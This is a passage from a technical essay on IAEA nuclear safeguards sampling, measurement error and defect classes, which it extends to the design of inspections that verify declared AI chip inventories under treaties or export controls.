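For a cheap test with a 5% error, the identification probability is 13% when 10% of the content is missing, 50% when 15% is missing and 89% when 20% is missing. The older rule, with γ at 0.2, treats all shortfalls below 20% as undetectable, so it ignores many that the test would detect.

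The threshold of three standard deviations limits false alarms. A correctly declared item exceeds it about once in 740 measurements. Even so, if an inspector measured 470 such items and the errors were independent, there would be a 47% chance of at least one false alarm. With a threshold of two standard deviations, the inspector could expect about 11 false alarms.

The full calculation has four steps:

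1. Assume that the thief tampers with r items and takes M/r from each.
2. Calculate the identification probability of each test for a shortfall of that size.
3. Combine these with the chances of selecting tampered items for each test, which gives the detection probability for that r.
4. Repeat this for other values of r, from the smallest possible number of items up to the whole stratum, and keep the lowest result.

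The last step matters in an example from Bevill and colleagues, who give invented but realistic figures for a stratum of 500 cylinders, each holding 60 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. The goal amount is 75 kg of uranium-235, one significant quantity for uranium of this kind. Inspectors measure 25 cylinders with a 15% error, 12 with a 2% error and seven with a 0.1% error. The formula gives these results:

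| Cylinders tampered with | Missing from each | Identification probability of the 15% test | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 99.9% | 16.8% |
| 3 | 41.7% | 35% | 15.8% |
| 4 | 31.3% | 9% | 16.0% |
| 10 | 12.5% | less than 1% | 33% |

The thief does best by tampering with three cylinders. That is one more than the minimum, but the 15% test then misses most of the tampered cylinders it measures. The difference is small here, and the detection probability is low in every row up to four cylinders because the inspectors test only 44 of the 500.

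### Errors that all measurements share

So far, we have assumed that the errors of different measurements are independent, but often they aren't. The IAEA distinguishes *random* error, which varies from one measurement to the next, from *systematic* error, which stays the same over a series of measurements. For example, a badly calibrated scale might read 1% too high for every drum.

Having several tampered items in the sample helps less when the test's errors are shared. In the store with 20 cans, suppose the errors are fully shared, so the test detects either all the tampered cans or none. The detection probability is then 36%, compared with 43% if the errors are independent. If the inspector tests all 20 cans, the probability is 50% with shared errors and 94% with independent ones.

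Most real measurements have both random error and error shared across items. Burr and colleagues account for this in the B terms of their formula by treating the errors of the selected items as correlated, with a stronger correlation when the shared part of the error is larger. They say that earlier calculations for item-by-item tests assumed purely random errors.

This is a good reason to be cautious about relying on the cheap test. Suppose a thief at the fuel plant takes a tenth of the uranium from each of 750 items. The cheap test has only a 13% chance of detecting the shortfall in any one item, but the 374 cheap tests would cover about 23 of the 750. If the errors were independent, the cheap tests alone would have a 96% chance of detecting the theft. If all the tests shared the same error, the chance would be at most 13%, regardless of the sample size. The older γ rule avoids this problem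 because it gives the cheap test no credit for detecting shortfalls of this size.

Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann's *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination* applies the same caution to nested plans by assuming that all the error is systematic, so a sample with several tampered items gives no better chance of detection than a sample with one. The detection probability is then the selection probability multiplied by the identification probability. A larger sample can therefore make up for an imperfect test only if the identification probability is above the required detection probability. If it is below, inspectors need a more accurate instrument.

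If a thief took the same amount from all 12,000 items at the fuel plant, each would lose only 125 grams, or 0.6% of its content, which is too little to detect in a single measurement with a 1% error. Inspectors can average the differences between their measurements and the operator's figures to look for an overall shortfall. *The effectiveness of sampling plans based on both item-by-item tests* describes this as a better way to detect bias defects than testing items one at a time. However, shared error limits what inspectors can learn from these averages.

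With n measurements, the variance of the average is:

σ² = σ_R²/n + σ_S²

σ_R is the random error of a single measurement and σ_S is the shared error. More measurements reduce the first term but not the second.

Suppose the random error is 1% and the shared error is 0.2%. The stratum contains 240,000 kg of uranium, so the shared error alone amounts to 480 kg. If inspectors raise an alarm when the estimated shortfall is more than three standard deviations, 20 measurements give an 18% chance of detecting the loss of 1,500 kg, and 100 measurements give 42%. Measuring all 12,000 items raises the chance to only 55%.

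Inspectors could lower the alarm threshold to 1.645 standard deviations. Measuring every item would then detect the theft 93% of the time, but one in 20 inventories with no theft would also cause an alarm. When the β that planners want is unattainable, as it is here, the IAEA tells them to accept a larger one.

The other option is to reduce the shared error. Inspectors can estimate it by measuring reference items whose content they know, and correct their results. Some error remains after the correction, and its size depends on how well they know the content of the reference items.

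## Measurement records: what nuclear tests detect

Sampling plans depend on accurate figures for measurement error. The IAEA gets these figures from records of how its instruments have performed in real plants.

The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) lists the current figures. A target value is the error that a typical plant laboratory, or an inspector in the field, should achieve in one measurement under normal conditions. It isn't the best result achieved, and plants aren't legally required to meet it. Most entries give the random and systematic errors separately as well as the total, because inspectors need both components when they add up many measurements.

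### Counting, seals and simple radiation tests

To look for gross defects, inspectors count the items, compare their identification numbers with the list and check some for radiation in case they are dummies. A common handheld gamma detector has a target uncertainty of about 7% when measuring the enrichment of low-enriched uranium in a steel cylinder, which is more than accurate enough to tell uranium from sand.

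A seal lets inspectors rely on an earlier measurement. They measure a container, close it with a loop of wire or optical fibre that runs through the seal, and on the next visit check the seal instead of measuring again. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, they have to examine the container and the wire as well as the seal. Otherwise a thief could leave the seal intact and cut a hole in the back of the container. VCOS, an older electronic seal, records when and for how long its loop was open. Its electronics are encased in a mixture of epoxy and ceramic that resists X-rays, which makes the design harder to copy.

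### Weighing and non-destructive assay

Weighing is by far the most accurate test that leaves the item intact. The target value is 0.03% for an electronic balance that takes up to 20 kg, which is 6 grams on a full load, and 0.07% for the load cells that weigh containers of up to 15 tonnes. But a scale can't distinguish uranium from other materials, so weighing wouldn't reveal that someone had replaced 4 kg of uranium powder with 4 kg of sand.

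Inspectors therefore combine weighing with *non-destructive assay*, which measures nuclear material through the wall of its container by the radiation it emits. For uranium, they often count the gamma rays that uranium-235 emits at one particular energy. The count rate gives the enrichment if the material is uniform and so thick that rays from deep inside can't get out. The detector therefore measures only the outer layer, so a thief might be able to hide sand in the middle of a drum without being detected.

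Neutrons pass through much more of the item than gamma rays do. Plutonium emits enough neutrons for inspectors to count directly. Uranium emits few, so the instrument sends neutrons into the item and counts the extra ones produced when uranium atoms split.

These are some of the 2022 target values, including laboratory tests for comparison. The last column applies the IAEA's threshold of three standard deviations and ignores the operator's own error:

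| Test | What it measures | Total error | Shortfall it recognises half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron counter | Plutonium in a waste drum | 11.2% | 34% |
| Handheld gamma detector | Enrichment of natural uranium oxide | 10.8% | 32% |
| Neutron collar | Uranium in a fresh fuel assembly | 4.5% | 14% |
| Cooled germanium gamma detector | Enrichment of low-enriched uranium oxide | 2.2% | 7% |
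| Neutron counter | Plutonium in a can of oxide | 1.1% | 3% |
| Portable laboratory | Uranium content of a fuel pellet | 0.22% | 0.7% |
| Chemical titration | Uranium content of a pure compound | 0.14% | 0.4% |

Nuclear Engineering International gives the usual error as 1–10% for non-destructive assay and 0.1–1% for laboratory analysis. The 2022 values mostly fit these ranges. One exception is measuring the enrichment of depleted uranium hexafluoride through 16 mm of steel, which has an error of about 20% because the material emits little of the radiation that inspectors measure and the steel absorbs much of it. The same kind of instrument can therefore detect a partial defect in one stratum but little more than an empty container in another.

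### Laboratory analysis

To detect bias defects, inspectors take a small amount of material from the item and have a laboratory analyse it. A typical sample is one fuel pellet or 10 to 20 grams of uranium powder. The laboratory might use titration, which involves dissolving the sample and measuring how much reagent is needed to react with all the uranium.

Inspectors can also bring a small laboratory, such as the IAEA's COMPUCEA system. An analyst dissolves about 5 grams of material in nitric acid, uses X-rays to measure the uranium concentration and counts gamma rays to determine the enrichment. For low-enriched fuel pellets, the target uncertainties are 0.22% for uranium content and 0.28% for enrichment. Combined with a weight accurate to 0.03%, these measurements give the amount of uranium-235 in a batch of pellets to within about 0.4%.

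Sampling can introduce more error than analysis. Samples of uranium powder from the same container typically differ enough to add a random error of 0.2%. Combined with the 0.14% error from titration, this gives a total of 0.24%, just within the 0.25% that inspectors at the 12,000-item fuel plant would need to find a shortfall of 1% per item. But if the operator's measurement has an error of the same size, the difference between the operator's and inspectors' measurements has an error of about 0.35%, and the test detects a 1% shortfall slightly less than half the time.

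Sampling error is much larger for dirty scrap, which is uranium mixed with other material from the factory floor. The error is around 10%, so even a perfect laboratory couldn't find a small shortfall.

### Spent fuel

Spent fuel contains plutonium and is so radioactive that it has to stay under several metres of water or behind thick shielding. Inspectors therefore can't weigh an assembly or scrape off a sample. The 2022 target values cover spent fuel dissolved in acid at a reprocessing plant, but have no table for intact spent assemblies.

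Inspectors can use the fuel's glow, known as *Cherenkov light*. It appears because radiation from the fuel drives electrons through the water faster than light travels in water. The standard handheld viewer filters out most visible light and amplifies the ultraviolet, so it works with the building's lights on. An inspector stands directly above an assembly and looks for bright regions next to the rods, a pattern that distinguishes irradiated fuel from other objects.

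Old or lightly used fuel may glow too weakly to see, and murky water can hide the glow. In those cases, inspectors lower a gamma detector into the pond and compare the radiation above the assembly with that above the gap beside it. For fuel that has cooled for more than four years, they look for caesium-137.

Checking a whole pond takes time, so inspectors try to avoid repeating it. *Nuclear Security Applications of Antineutrino Detectors* (2009) describes the IAEA's routine. Inspectors verified the pond during the physical inventory and then relied on cameras, sometimes with seals on the pond's cover plates. Every three months, they checked that the cameras and seals were still working and intact. At a pond without them, inspectors had to verify all the fuel again every three months.

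Missing rods are harder to detect, and planners don't rely on the handheld viewer to find them. The viewer also keeps no record of what the inspector saw. Sweden and Canada began work on a more sensitive device in 1993, according to the Canadian Safeguards Support Program (CSSP). They produced a digital camera whose sensor registers 52% of the ultraviolet light that reaches it at a wavelength of 300 nanometres.

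The Swedish nuclear inspectorate, SKI, published results from trials of the prototype at Swedish reactor ponds. Several of the assemblies tested had missing rods. The gaps were easy to detect unless they lay under the assembly's lifting handle, which blocks the view from above. Viewing those gaps from an angle seemed promising. Grape, Jacobsson Svärd and Lindberg (2014) described two ways to analyse the images, one using the total amount of light from the assembly and the other using the pattern of the light.

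Krieger and colleagues use a threshold of a 30% loss of rods for the camera, which is much more cautious than the Swedish trials might suggest. They take it from field trials with several types of fuel that had spent different lengths of time in the reactor and in cooling. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because a gap in plain view in one assembly is easier to detect than a loss anywhere in any assembly.

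A thief could take a lot of plutonium from an assembly while staying below the 30% threshold. A large assembly from a pressurised water reactor might have 250 rods containing 9 kg of plutonium in total. A thief could take 74 of them, with about 2.7 kg of plutonium or a third of a significant quantity, and the plan would assign the camera no chance of detecting the theft.

The camera is also slower in practice than planned. The nested plan for the pond of 2,500 assemblies allowed one minute for each of 543 camera tests. Krieger and colleagues report that tests in recent inspections took about two minutes each, depending on the water, the image contrast and the fuel. At that rate, the camera work would take about 18 hours instead of nine.

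To find single missing rods, inspectors need the ring-shaped gamma scanner. Its two detectors rotate around the assembly, and a computer reconstructs a cross-section from the readings, much like a medical scan. *Fuel rod classification from Passive Gamma Emission Tomography* (2020) describes a way to test the scanner on real fuel without removing any rods. Many assemblies have water channels in place of some rods, and some have shorter rods that don't reach the top. A good scan should classify all of these positions as empty.

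In the reported cases, the software correctly identified positions with no rod at the height scanned. In three assemblies from Russian-designed VVER-440 reactors, it classified the central water channel as missing a rod. Another assembly, a GE12, had two water channels and 14 short rods. The software identified the channels from a scan at the normal height and the short-rod positions from a scan above the ends of those rods.

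This is good evidence that the scanner can find a water-filled gap, but weaker evidence about dummy rods, because a steel rod absorbs gamma rays and water mostly lets them through.

### Estimating errors from paired measurements

The IAEA can't learn the error of a field instrument by reading the manufacturer's brochure. Instead, it uses *paired measurements*. For each item in the sample, it has the operator's declared value, O, and the inspector's measured value, I. The relative difference between them is:

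d = (O − I) / O

The IAEA has collected such pairs for more than 30 years. Its analysts check the data, remove outliers and calculate first estimates of the random and systematic errors. Outside experts then review the estimates before they become target values. When there are too few pairs, the experts supply provisional values from technical calculations or experiments.

To separate the two kinds of error, analysts group the pairs by inspection. Suppose three inspections each produced two pairs, with these differences:

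| Inspection | Differences | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4%, +2% | +3% |
| 2 | +1%, −1% | 0% |
| 3 | −2%, −4% | −3% |

The two results within each inspection differ only a little. This scatter comes from random error, which has a standard deviation of 1.4% here. The inspection averages differ much more, which suggests that something changed between visits, such as the detector's calibration. After subtracting the part of the variation between averages that random error explains, the systematic error is 2.8%.

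Analysts may also want to know whose measurements are at fault. Frank Grubbs published a method for this in 1948. A drum with more uranium should give a higher reading on both instruments, so the variation that the two sets of readings share is real variation between drums, and the rest of the variation in each set is that instrument's error.

Grubbs' method can fail badly with few data. In *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty*, Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016) present real measurements of four drums of uranium oxide in each of three inspections. In two inspections, drums with higher operator values tended to have lower inspector values, so the method gives a negative variance for the drums' contents, which is impossible.

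Paired data are still valuable because they include errors that nobody thought of. Analysts can also calculate an instrument's error from its known sources, such as the number of gamma rays counted and the thickness of the container. *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards* (Burr, Bonner and colleagues) compares the two approaches for gamma measurements of uranium. Calculations gave a random error of roughly 0.5% to 1%. Paired data for drums of uranium oxide gave 2% to 4%, and for some items the total error was between 4% and 20%. Real drums have uneven contents and stand in buildings where conditions change, so an error estimate from a calculation or a controlled laboratory trial can be several times too low.

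The paired method assumes that the operator's past declarations were honest. If an operator had been overstating some items all along, the analysts would attribute the differences to measurement error. They would then plan with an error estimate that was too large and raise the alarm threshold.

### The D statistic

To find a small shortfall spread over many items, inspectors average the differences between the operator's figures and their own. The *D statistic* scales this average up to the whole stratum:

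D = N × (sum of the differences O − I) / n

The result is an estimate of how much material is missing.

Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 1 kg of plutonium each, and a thief takes 40 grams from every can, or 8 kg in total. The inspector's instrument has a random error of 5% and a systematic error of 0.5%, while the operator's errors are 1% and 0.1%. A 4% shortfall in a single can is well within the normal error, so the test detects it only about 1% of the time. An inspector who measures 22 cans has roughly a 20% chance of getting at least one alarm.

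The D statistic is far more likely to reveal the theft from the same 22 measurements. Its standard deviation is 2.4 kg. If the inspector raises an alarm when D exceeds about 4 kg, the chance of detecting the theft is 95%. This threshold also causes a false alarm in 5% of honest inventories, compared with 3% for the tests on individual cans.

The IAEA uses both methods because each can detect thefts that the other might miss. If the thief emptied eight cans instead, there would be a 39% chance that the sample contained none of them, and D would then show nothing unusual. If the sample did contain one, testing that can would expose the theft without D.

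D also becomes less certain when the items' contents vary and the errors grow with the contents. In an example from Burr and colleagues' 2016 study, contents with a standard deviation of 50% raised the standard deviation of D by 15%.

### How many past measurements are enough

The 4 kg threshold is right only if the inspector knows the measurement errors. The same study used a simulation to see how many past pairs the inspector needs to know them. The simulated store again had 200 items averaging 1 kg, with the errors used above. The researchers therefore knew that inspectors need 22 measurements for a 95% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg with a 5% false alarm rate.

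In each of at least 100,000 runs, the computer generated results for past inspections, used them to estimate the errors, and calculated how many measurements the next inspection would need. The simulated histories ranged from two inspections with two pairs each to five inspections with 100 pairs each.

When the correct sample size was 22 items, the size calculated from four past pairs was typically off by about 13. With the larger histories, it was typically off by six to eight. Burr and colleagues conclude that four pairs are too few for the D statistic and for tests on individual items. They consider three to five inspections with ten pairs each realistic, but not 100 pairs per inspection.

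Inspectors who measured nine cans instead of 22, and still set the alarm at 4 kg, would detect the theft 87% of the time. They would also accuse 13% of honest operators, more than twice as many as they intended.

Even 500 past pairs leave a typical error of about six items, probably because the systematic error changes from one inspection to the next. Five inspections therefore provide only five examples of it, however many items the inspectors measure each time. Even if random error is negligible, inspectors have about a 26% chance of estimating the systematic error at less than a third of its true size after two inspections, and about a 2% chance after five. An inspectorate that is new to an instrument should therefore spread its trial measurements over many visits and recalibrations.

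These results also assume normally distributed errors. When Burr and colleagues tried a different distribution, the uncertainty about D's standard deviation became larger still.

### How often inspectors meet their goals

A plan's detection probability also depends on whether inspectors can carry it out. Equipment fails, operators can't always move fuel on the right day, and some items are out of reach. The IAEA describes such problems in its annual Safeguards Implementation Report.

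The reports used to say how often inspectors had met their goals. Heinonen (2017), in *A return to transparent safeguards reporting*, collected the figures. He had been the IAEA's Deputy Director General for Safeguards. In 2000, the agency assessed a "quantity" goal, which covered the work needed to conclude that nobody had diverted a significant quantity, and a separate "timeliness" goal. The 2010 report gave a single figure for whether a facility's objectives had been met, divided among four groups of states. Adding up those groups gives:

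| Facilities | Quantity goal fully met, 2000 | Objectives met, 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | 158 of 182 | 178 of 194 |
| Reprocessing plants | 3 of 4 | 7 of 8 |
| Enrichment plants | 6 of 9 | 11 of 14 |
| Conversion and fuel fabrication plants | 34 of 38 | 41 of 52 |
| Other facilities | 109 of 119 | 218 of 235 |

Inspectors fully met the goal at 88% of facilities in 2000 and met their objectives at 90% of those evaluated in 2010. The measures differed between the two years, so the higher figure isn't evidence of improvement. In 2010, inspectors met their objectives at 80% of the plants that process loose material, compared with 92% of the reactors.

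The figures on inspection goals show whether inspectors completed the required work, not how often their tests recognised a defective item, so meeting a goal is not evidence that they would have caught a thief. When inspectors miss a goal, Heinonen explains, the agency looks into the reasons, asks the state to correct the problem and judges how much the failure matters. The miss alone is not evidence of a theft.

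Heinonen complains that even this information disappeared. The 2000 report analysed the reasons for each failure without naming the facility or the country. Later reports left this analysis out. The 2015 report included more about costs but gave no figures on whether inspectors had met their goals. Its tables list 580 inspections at power reactors in the largest group of states, but not the number of those reactors where inspectors met their goals. Heinonen accepts that the IAEA has to protect confidential information, and that some of the change came from its move away from a fixed checklist for every facility. But the agency still sets minimum goals for quantity and timeliness, and he argues that member states should be able to see whether its inspectors meet them.

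## The three defect classes applied to chips

The IAEA defined gross, partial and bias defects for nuclear material, and no published inspection proposal seems to have applied them to AI chips. The following definitions are an extension of the IAEA's scheme, and a chip inspectorate might draw the lines differently:

- **Gross defect:** the declared chip is absent, is dead although listed as working, or is a dummy.
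- **Partial defect:** a lower-grade chip is in the place of the declared one.
- **Bias defect:** the chip is the declared model, but its speed, memory or links are slightly worse than declared.

Dummies are a realistic worry. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an indictment over an alleged smuggling scheme that used non-working copies of servers to fool inspectors.

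Dead chips need their own rule, because an operator who could remove chips from the list by reporting them as broken could easily hide working ones. The IAEA warns that operators can conceal a diversion of nuclear material in the same way, through unverified discards and transfers to waste. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty under which states would have to keep counting broken chips as working until the treaty's technical body certified their destruction. The list would also need to record each chip's condition, so that an inspector who finds a dead chip has a declaration to compare it with.

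### Choosing the item

The same loss can fall into different classes depending on what counts as an item. Suppose a rack should hold 72 chips in 18 trays of four, as in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, but two trays are empty, so eight chips are missing. The rack stands in a hall with 99 identical racks.

| Item | Defective items | Missing from each | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 8 | 100% | Gross |
| Tray | 2 | 100% | Gross |
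| Rack | 1 | 11% | Partial |
| Hall | 1 | 0.1% | Bias |

All four descriptions are valid because the IAEA's definitions apply to "an item or a batch". The definitions contain no percentages, so an inspectorate could also call the 11% shortfall a bias defect.

The choice of item determines the test. If the item is a chip or a tray, somebody only has to look into the slot. If it is a rack, inspectors could try to measure the whole rack, for example by its power draw. Under the IAEA's convention, the measurement error should be at most a quarter of the shortfall, which would be 2.8% for the rack. For the hall, the limit would be 0.03%, which is probably out of reach because power draw changes with the chips' workload.

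The choice of item also determines whether sampling can reveal undeclared chips. Sampling from the list of declared chips can't reveal extra ones. Inspectors can find them by sampling racks and checking every slot, or by sampling slots from a list that includes the empty ones, because an undeclared chip then makes the record for a listed rack or slot false. Neither method can find chips in an undeclared building.

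### Choosing the quantity

A can of plutonium has one declared quantity, its mass, while a can of uranium has two, the total mass of uranium and the mass of uranium-235. If a thief replaces 20 kg of uranium enriched to 4% with 20 kg of natural uranium, the total mass is unchanged, but 82% of the uranium-235 is missing.

A chip has at least four relevant quantities. Arithmetic speed is the number of calculations per second, usually measured in teraflops, or trillions of floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. Memory size is how much data the chip can store nearby, and memory bandwidth is how fast it can read that data. Link speed is how fast it exchanges data with neighbouring chips.

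Three Nvidia chips from the same generation show how these can differ:

| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic speed (16-bit numbers) | 989 teraflops | 989 teraflops | 148 teraflops |
| Memory size | 80 GB | 80 GB | 96 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| Link speed | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s |

The H100's speed and memory size match the figures that Scher and colleagues use. The other figures are commonly quoted for these chips, and an inspectorate would need to confirm them with Nvidia.

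Nvidia designed the H800 and H20 for Chinese customers under American export limits. The rules of October 2022 covered chips that had both high arithmetic speed and fast links, so Nvidia slowed the links on the H800 and kept the arithmetic speed. A year later, the United States dropped link speed as a criterion, and Nvidia produced the H20, which has fast links but much lower arithmetic speed.

An H20 in a slot declared as an H100 lacks 85% of the declared arithmetic speed, which is close to a gross defect. It has no defect in memory size or bandwidth, both of which exceed the declared values by about a fifth. An H800 in the same slot has no defect in arithmetic speed or memory but lacks 56% of the declared link speed.

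The purpose of the agreement determines which quantity matters most. Training a large model takes a lot of arithmetic spread over many chips, so arithmetic speed and link speed both matter. When a finished model generates text, the chips often spend more time waiting for data from memory than calculating, so an H20 can do this work about as well as an H100.

Scher and colleagues use arithmetic speed as their main measure, arguing that properties such as memory matter less overall. They define an H100-equivalent as 989 teraflops of 16-bit arithmetic, so an H20 counts as 0.15 H100-equivalents.

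Even arithmetic speed needs a careful definition. Nvidia's brochures list the H100 at 1,979 teraflops, twice the usual figure of 989, by assuming that the chip can skip half the numbers in a calculation because they are zero. An honest operator who copied the brochure would overstate every chip's speed by a factor of two. Chips also calculate about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. To handle both problems, Scher and colleagues ignore the gain from skipped zeros and multiply the speed by the number of bits in each number. This gives the H100 a "total processing performance" of 989 × 16 = 15,824.

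An agreement can also combine several quantities. In the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, a cluster needs monitoring if it exceeds 16 H100s in *either* arithmetic speed or memory size. An operator could assemble 106 H20s without exceeding the speed limit, but only 13 without exceeding the memory limit. The US government's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, instead required cloud providers to report clusters that exceeded *both* 10^20 operations per second and a networking speed of 100 gigabits per second (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). An operator can avoid such a rule by reducing only one of the two quantities, much as Nvidia did with the H800.

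The safer approach for inspections is to have operators declare every relevant quantity and to treat a chip as defective if any of them is wrong. This causes more false alarms. At the usual threshold, four independent tests would wrongly flag about one correct item in 185, compared with one in 740 for a single test.

### Chips can't be skimmed

A thief can collect 8 kg of plutonium by taking 100 grams from each of 80 cans, but nobody can make another 100 H100s by taking 5% of the speed from each of 2,000. To move computing power elsewhere, an operator has to remove whole chips and then leave the slots empty or put something else in them.

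Suppose an operator wants to add 100 H100-equivalents to a secret site. The operator must remove 100 H100s if their slots are left empty, or 118 if H20s replace them, because each H20 could have added 0.15 H100-equivalents at the secret site.

This removes most of the savings from a nested sampling plan. At the fuel plant, evading the less precise test meant tampering with five times as many containers, so a few precise measurements were enough. With chips, evading a test that can't distinguish an H20 from an H100 raises the number of false items only from 100 to 118. In a stratum of 10,000 chips, the sample needed for a 95% chance of detection falls only from 296 to 251. Inspectors would therefore need the better test for most of the sample.

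Substitutes nearly as good as the original would spread the diversion over more chips. If they were 5% slower than an H100, the operator would have to make 2,000 swaps to gain 100 H100-equivalents. But an operator with 2,000 undeclared chips of that quality could use them at the secret site instead. Bias defects are therefore an unlikely way to divert computing power, though a declaration can still contain small accidental errors.

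Slightly understating a chip's performance is much more useful to an operator than slightly overstating it. An operator who lists 2,000 H100s as 5% slower than they are hides the computing capacity of 100 H100s without moving any hardware.

### Chips that are better than declared

Whether an operator would overstate or understate its chip holdings depends on the rules. If an export licence requires chips to stay at a site, a buyer who has resold them has a reason to keep them on the list. If an agreement caps computing power, operators have a reason to list their chips as less powerful than they are.

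The IAEA distinguishes one-sided tests, which look only for a loss, from two-sided tests, which look for a loss or a gain. The usual one-sided threshold would overlook an understated chip. Adding a second threshold, three standard deviations above the declaration, would catch such chips and double the false alarm rate to about one in 370 items.

The closest nuclear parallel is uranium enriched above its declared level. A container with 20 kg of uranium declared at 4% enrichment should hold 0.8 kg of uranium-235. If the uranium is enriched to 20%, it holds 4 kg. The total weight is correct, but the operator has material much closer to weapons grade than the records show. Inspectors can discover this by measuring the enrichment, as they could discover an H100 listed as an H20 by identifying the chip.

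Cotton swipes give nuclear inspectors a second way to find such material. A laboratory measures the isotopes in single particles from the swipes, which may reveal the higher enrichment even after the operator has moved the uranium away. A faster chip leaves no comparable trace in the rack if the operator removes it before the visit.

The defect classes don't fit understated chips well. An item can't lose more than 100% of its declared content, but an H100 listed as an H20 has nearly seven times its declared arithmetic speed. The sampling formula depends on the undeclared capacity per item, which is 0.85 H100-equivalents here. Hiding 1,000 H100-equivalents this way would take 1,176 false entries.

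Speed tests are also weaker evidence in this direction. An operator can slow a fast chip down, for example by limiting its power, but can't make a slow chip exceed what its hardware allows. If the chip under test did the work itself, a fast result shows that it is at least that fast, but a slow result that matches a modest declaration doesn't rule out a better chip.

This table brings the classes together, with the largest acceptable errors again set at a quarter of the shortfall:

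| Class | Nuclear case | Chip case | Test needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | Emptied can or dummy fuel assembly | Empty slot, dead chip listed as working, or dummy | Attributes test for a working accelerator |
| Partial | Natural uranium declared as enriched | H20 listed as an H100 | Identification of the model, or a speed measurement with an error of up to 21% |
| Bias | 5% missing from each can | Declared model with 5% less speed | Speed measurement with an error of up to 1.25% |
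| Better than declared | Uranium enriched above its declared level | H100 listed as an H20 | Identification of the hardware, because the operator can slow the chip during a speed test |

### What a goal amount could rest on

For chips, the goal amount M would be a number of H100-equivalents, but there is no physical threshold, like the amount of material needed for a bomb, to determine that number. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives no precise definition of "large-scale" computing, on the grounds that doing so could misleadingly suggest that a specific quantity is known to be especially significant.

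One option is to borrow a limit from a proposed agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare several. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Miotti and colleagues, would require licences above 10^17 FLOP per second and prohibit anything above 10^19. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes stricter verification for clusters capable of 10^18 and a limit of 10^20 for running AI. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) instead assumes that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. Dividing the speed limits by 989 teraflops gives these candidates for M:

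| Basis | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Largest unmonitored cluster, Scher and colleagues | 16 |
| Licensing, *A Narrow Path* | about 100 |
| Stricter verification, *Keep the Future Human* | about 1,000 |
| Prohibition, *A Narrow Path* | about 10,000 |
| Limit for running AI, *Keep the Future Human* | about 100,000 |

The largest is more than 6,000 times the smallest. With the limit of 16, inspectors at a site with 10,000 chips would have to test about a sixth of them for a 95% chance of detection.

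These limits also had other purposes. Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips partly because individuals rarely own more than that, since 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so their limit doesn't imply that a cluster becomes dangerous at 17 chips.

A better basis might be the number of chips an operator needs to complete a prohibited training run before inspectors return. If C is the size of the run in FLOP and T is the time between inspections in seconds, then:

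M = C / (speed of one H100 × share of that speed achieved in practice × T)

If the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed, which is a plausible figure but only an assumption, the formula gives these values:

| Size of the training run | 30 days | 90 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP, the ban proposed by Scher and colleagues | 975 | 325 | 80 |
| 10^25 FLOP, the EU AI Act's threshold for systemic risk | 9,750 | 3,250 | 800 |
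| 10^27 FLOP, the limit in *Keep the Future Human* | 975,000 | 325,000 | 80,000 |

An operator with half as many chips can finish the same training run in twice the time, but a thief with half the plutonium needed for a bomb can't build one by waiting longer.

The sampling mathematics can accommodate this. Suppose inspectors visit every 90 days and use the 90-day value of M. An operator who diverts a quarter of M needs a year to finish the run, which gives inspectors four chances to detect the diversion. If they draw a fresh sample each time, the probabilities of missing it at each visit multiply to about the same β as in a single inspection for the diversion of all of M. Monthly visits would triple M and reduce each sample to about a third, so the number of tests per year would hardly change.

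M should apply to a whole country, since an operator could collect chips from several sites. The secret chips might not even need to be in one place. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn that several groups of, for example, 5,000 chips could carry out a large training run together.

Inspectors could also consider which diversions other methods would miss. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, because their cooling equipment is conspicuous. A site with 100 H100s fits into a 12-metre container and has no noticeable external cooling. Inspections of declared sites would therefore be most useful for detecting diversions of fewer than 10,000 chips. The threshold is uncertain, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge, because it rests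 on a single analysis and concealment could hide larger sites.

A very small M has the opposite problem. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide are unaccounted for, meaning that public information doesn't reveal who owns them. Most may be in ordinary use. But if a country could already have thousands of chips outside its declared inventory, detecting the loss of 16 from a declared site would provide little extra assurance.

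The value inspectors choose for M may become outdated. A bomb needs as much plutonium today as it did in 1970, but better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computing power every year. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) offers a partial answer, which is that governing the frontier as it moves may be enough, because developers with more computing power will probably stay ahead of those with less. M could then be a fixed share of the computing power used in the largest training runs, and would grow with them.

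That answer doesn't work for Scher and colleagues, who want to stop the frontier from moving. Under their treaty, the head of the technical body could change the limits immediately if waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council, initially the United States and China, approved it. If the limit on training runs fell by half, M would also fall by half, and inspectors would have to test about twice as many chips.

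## Design studies: proposed chip inspections

Most published proposals for chip inspections are part of larger plans to verify an AI treaty or enforce export controls. Typically, inspectors would compare serial numbers with a register, and several proposals would have them check only a random sample. Two studies from 2023 calculate how large that sample would have to be, but the later designs discussed here do not specify a size.

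### Sampling chips to catch a training run

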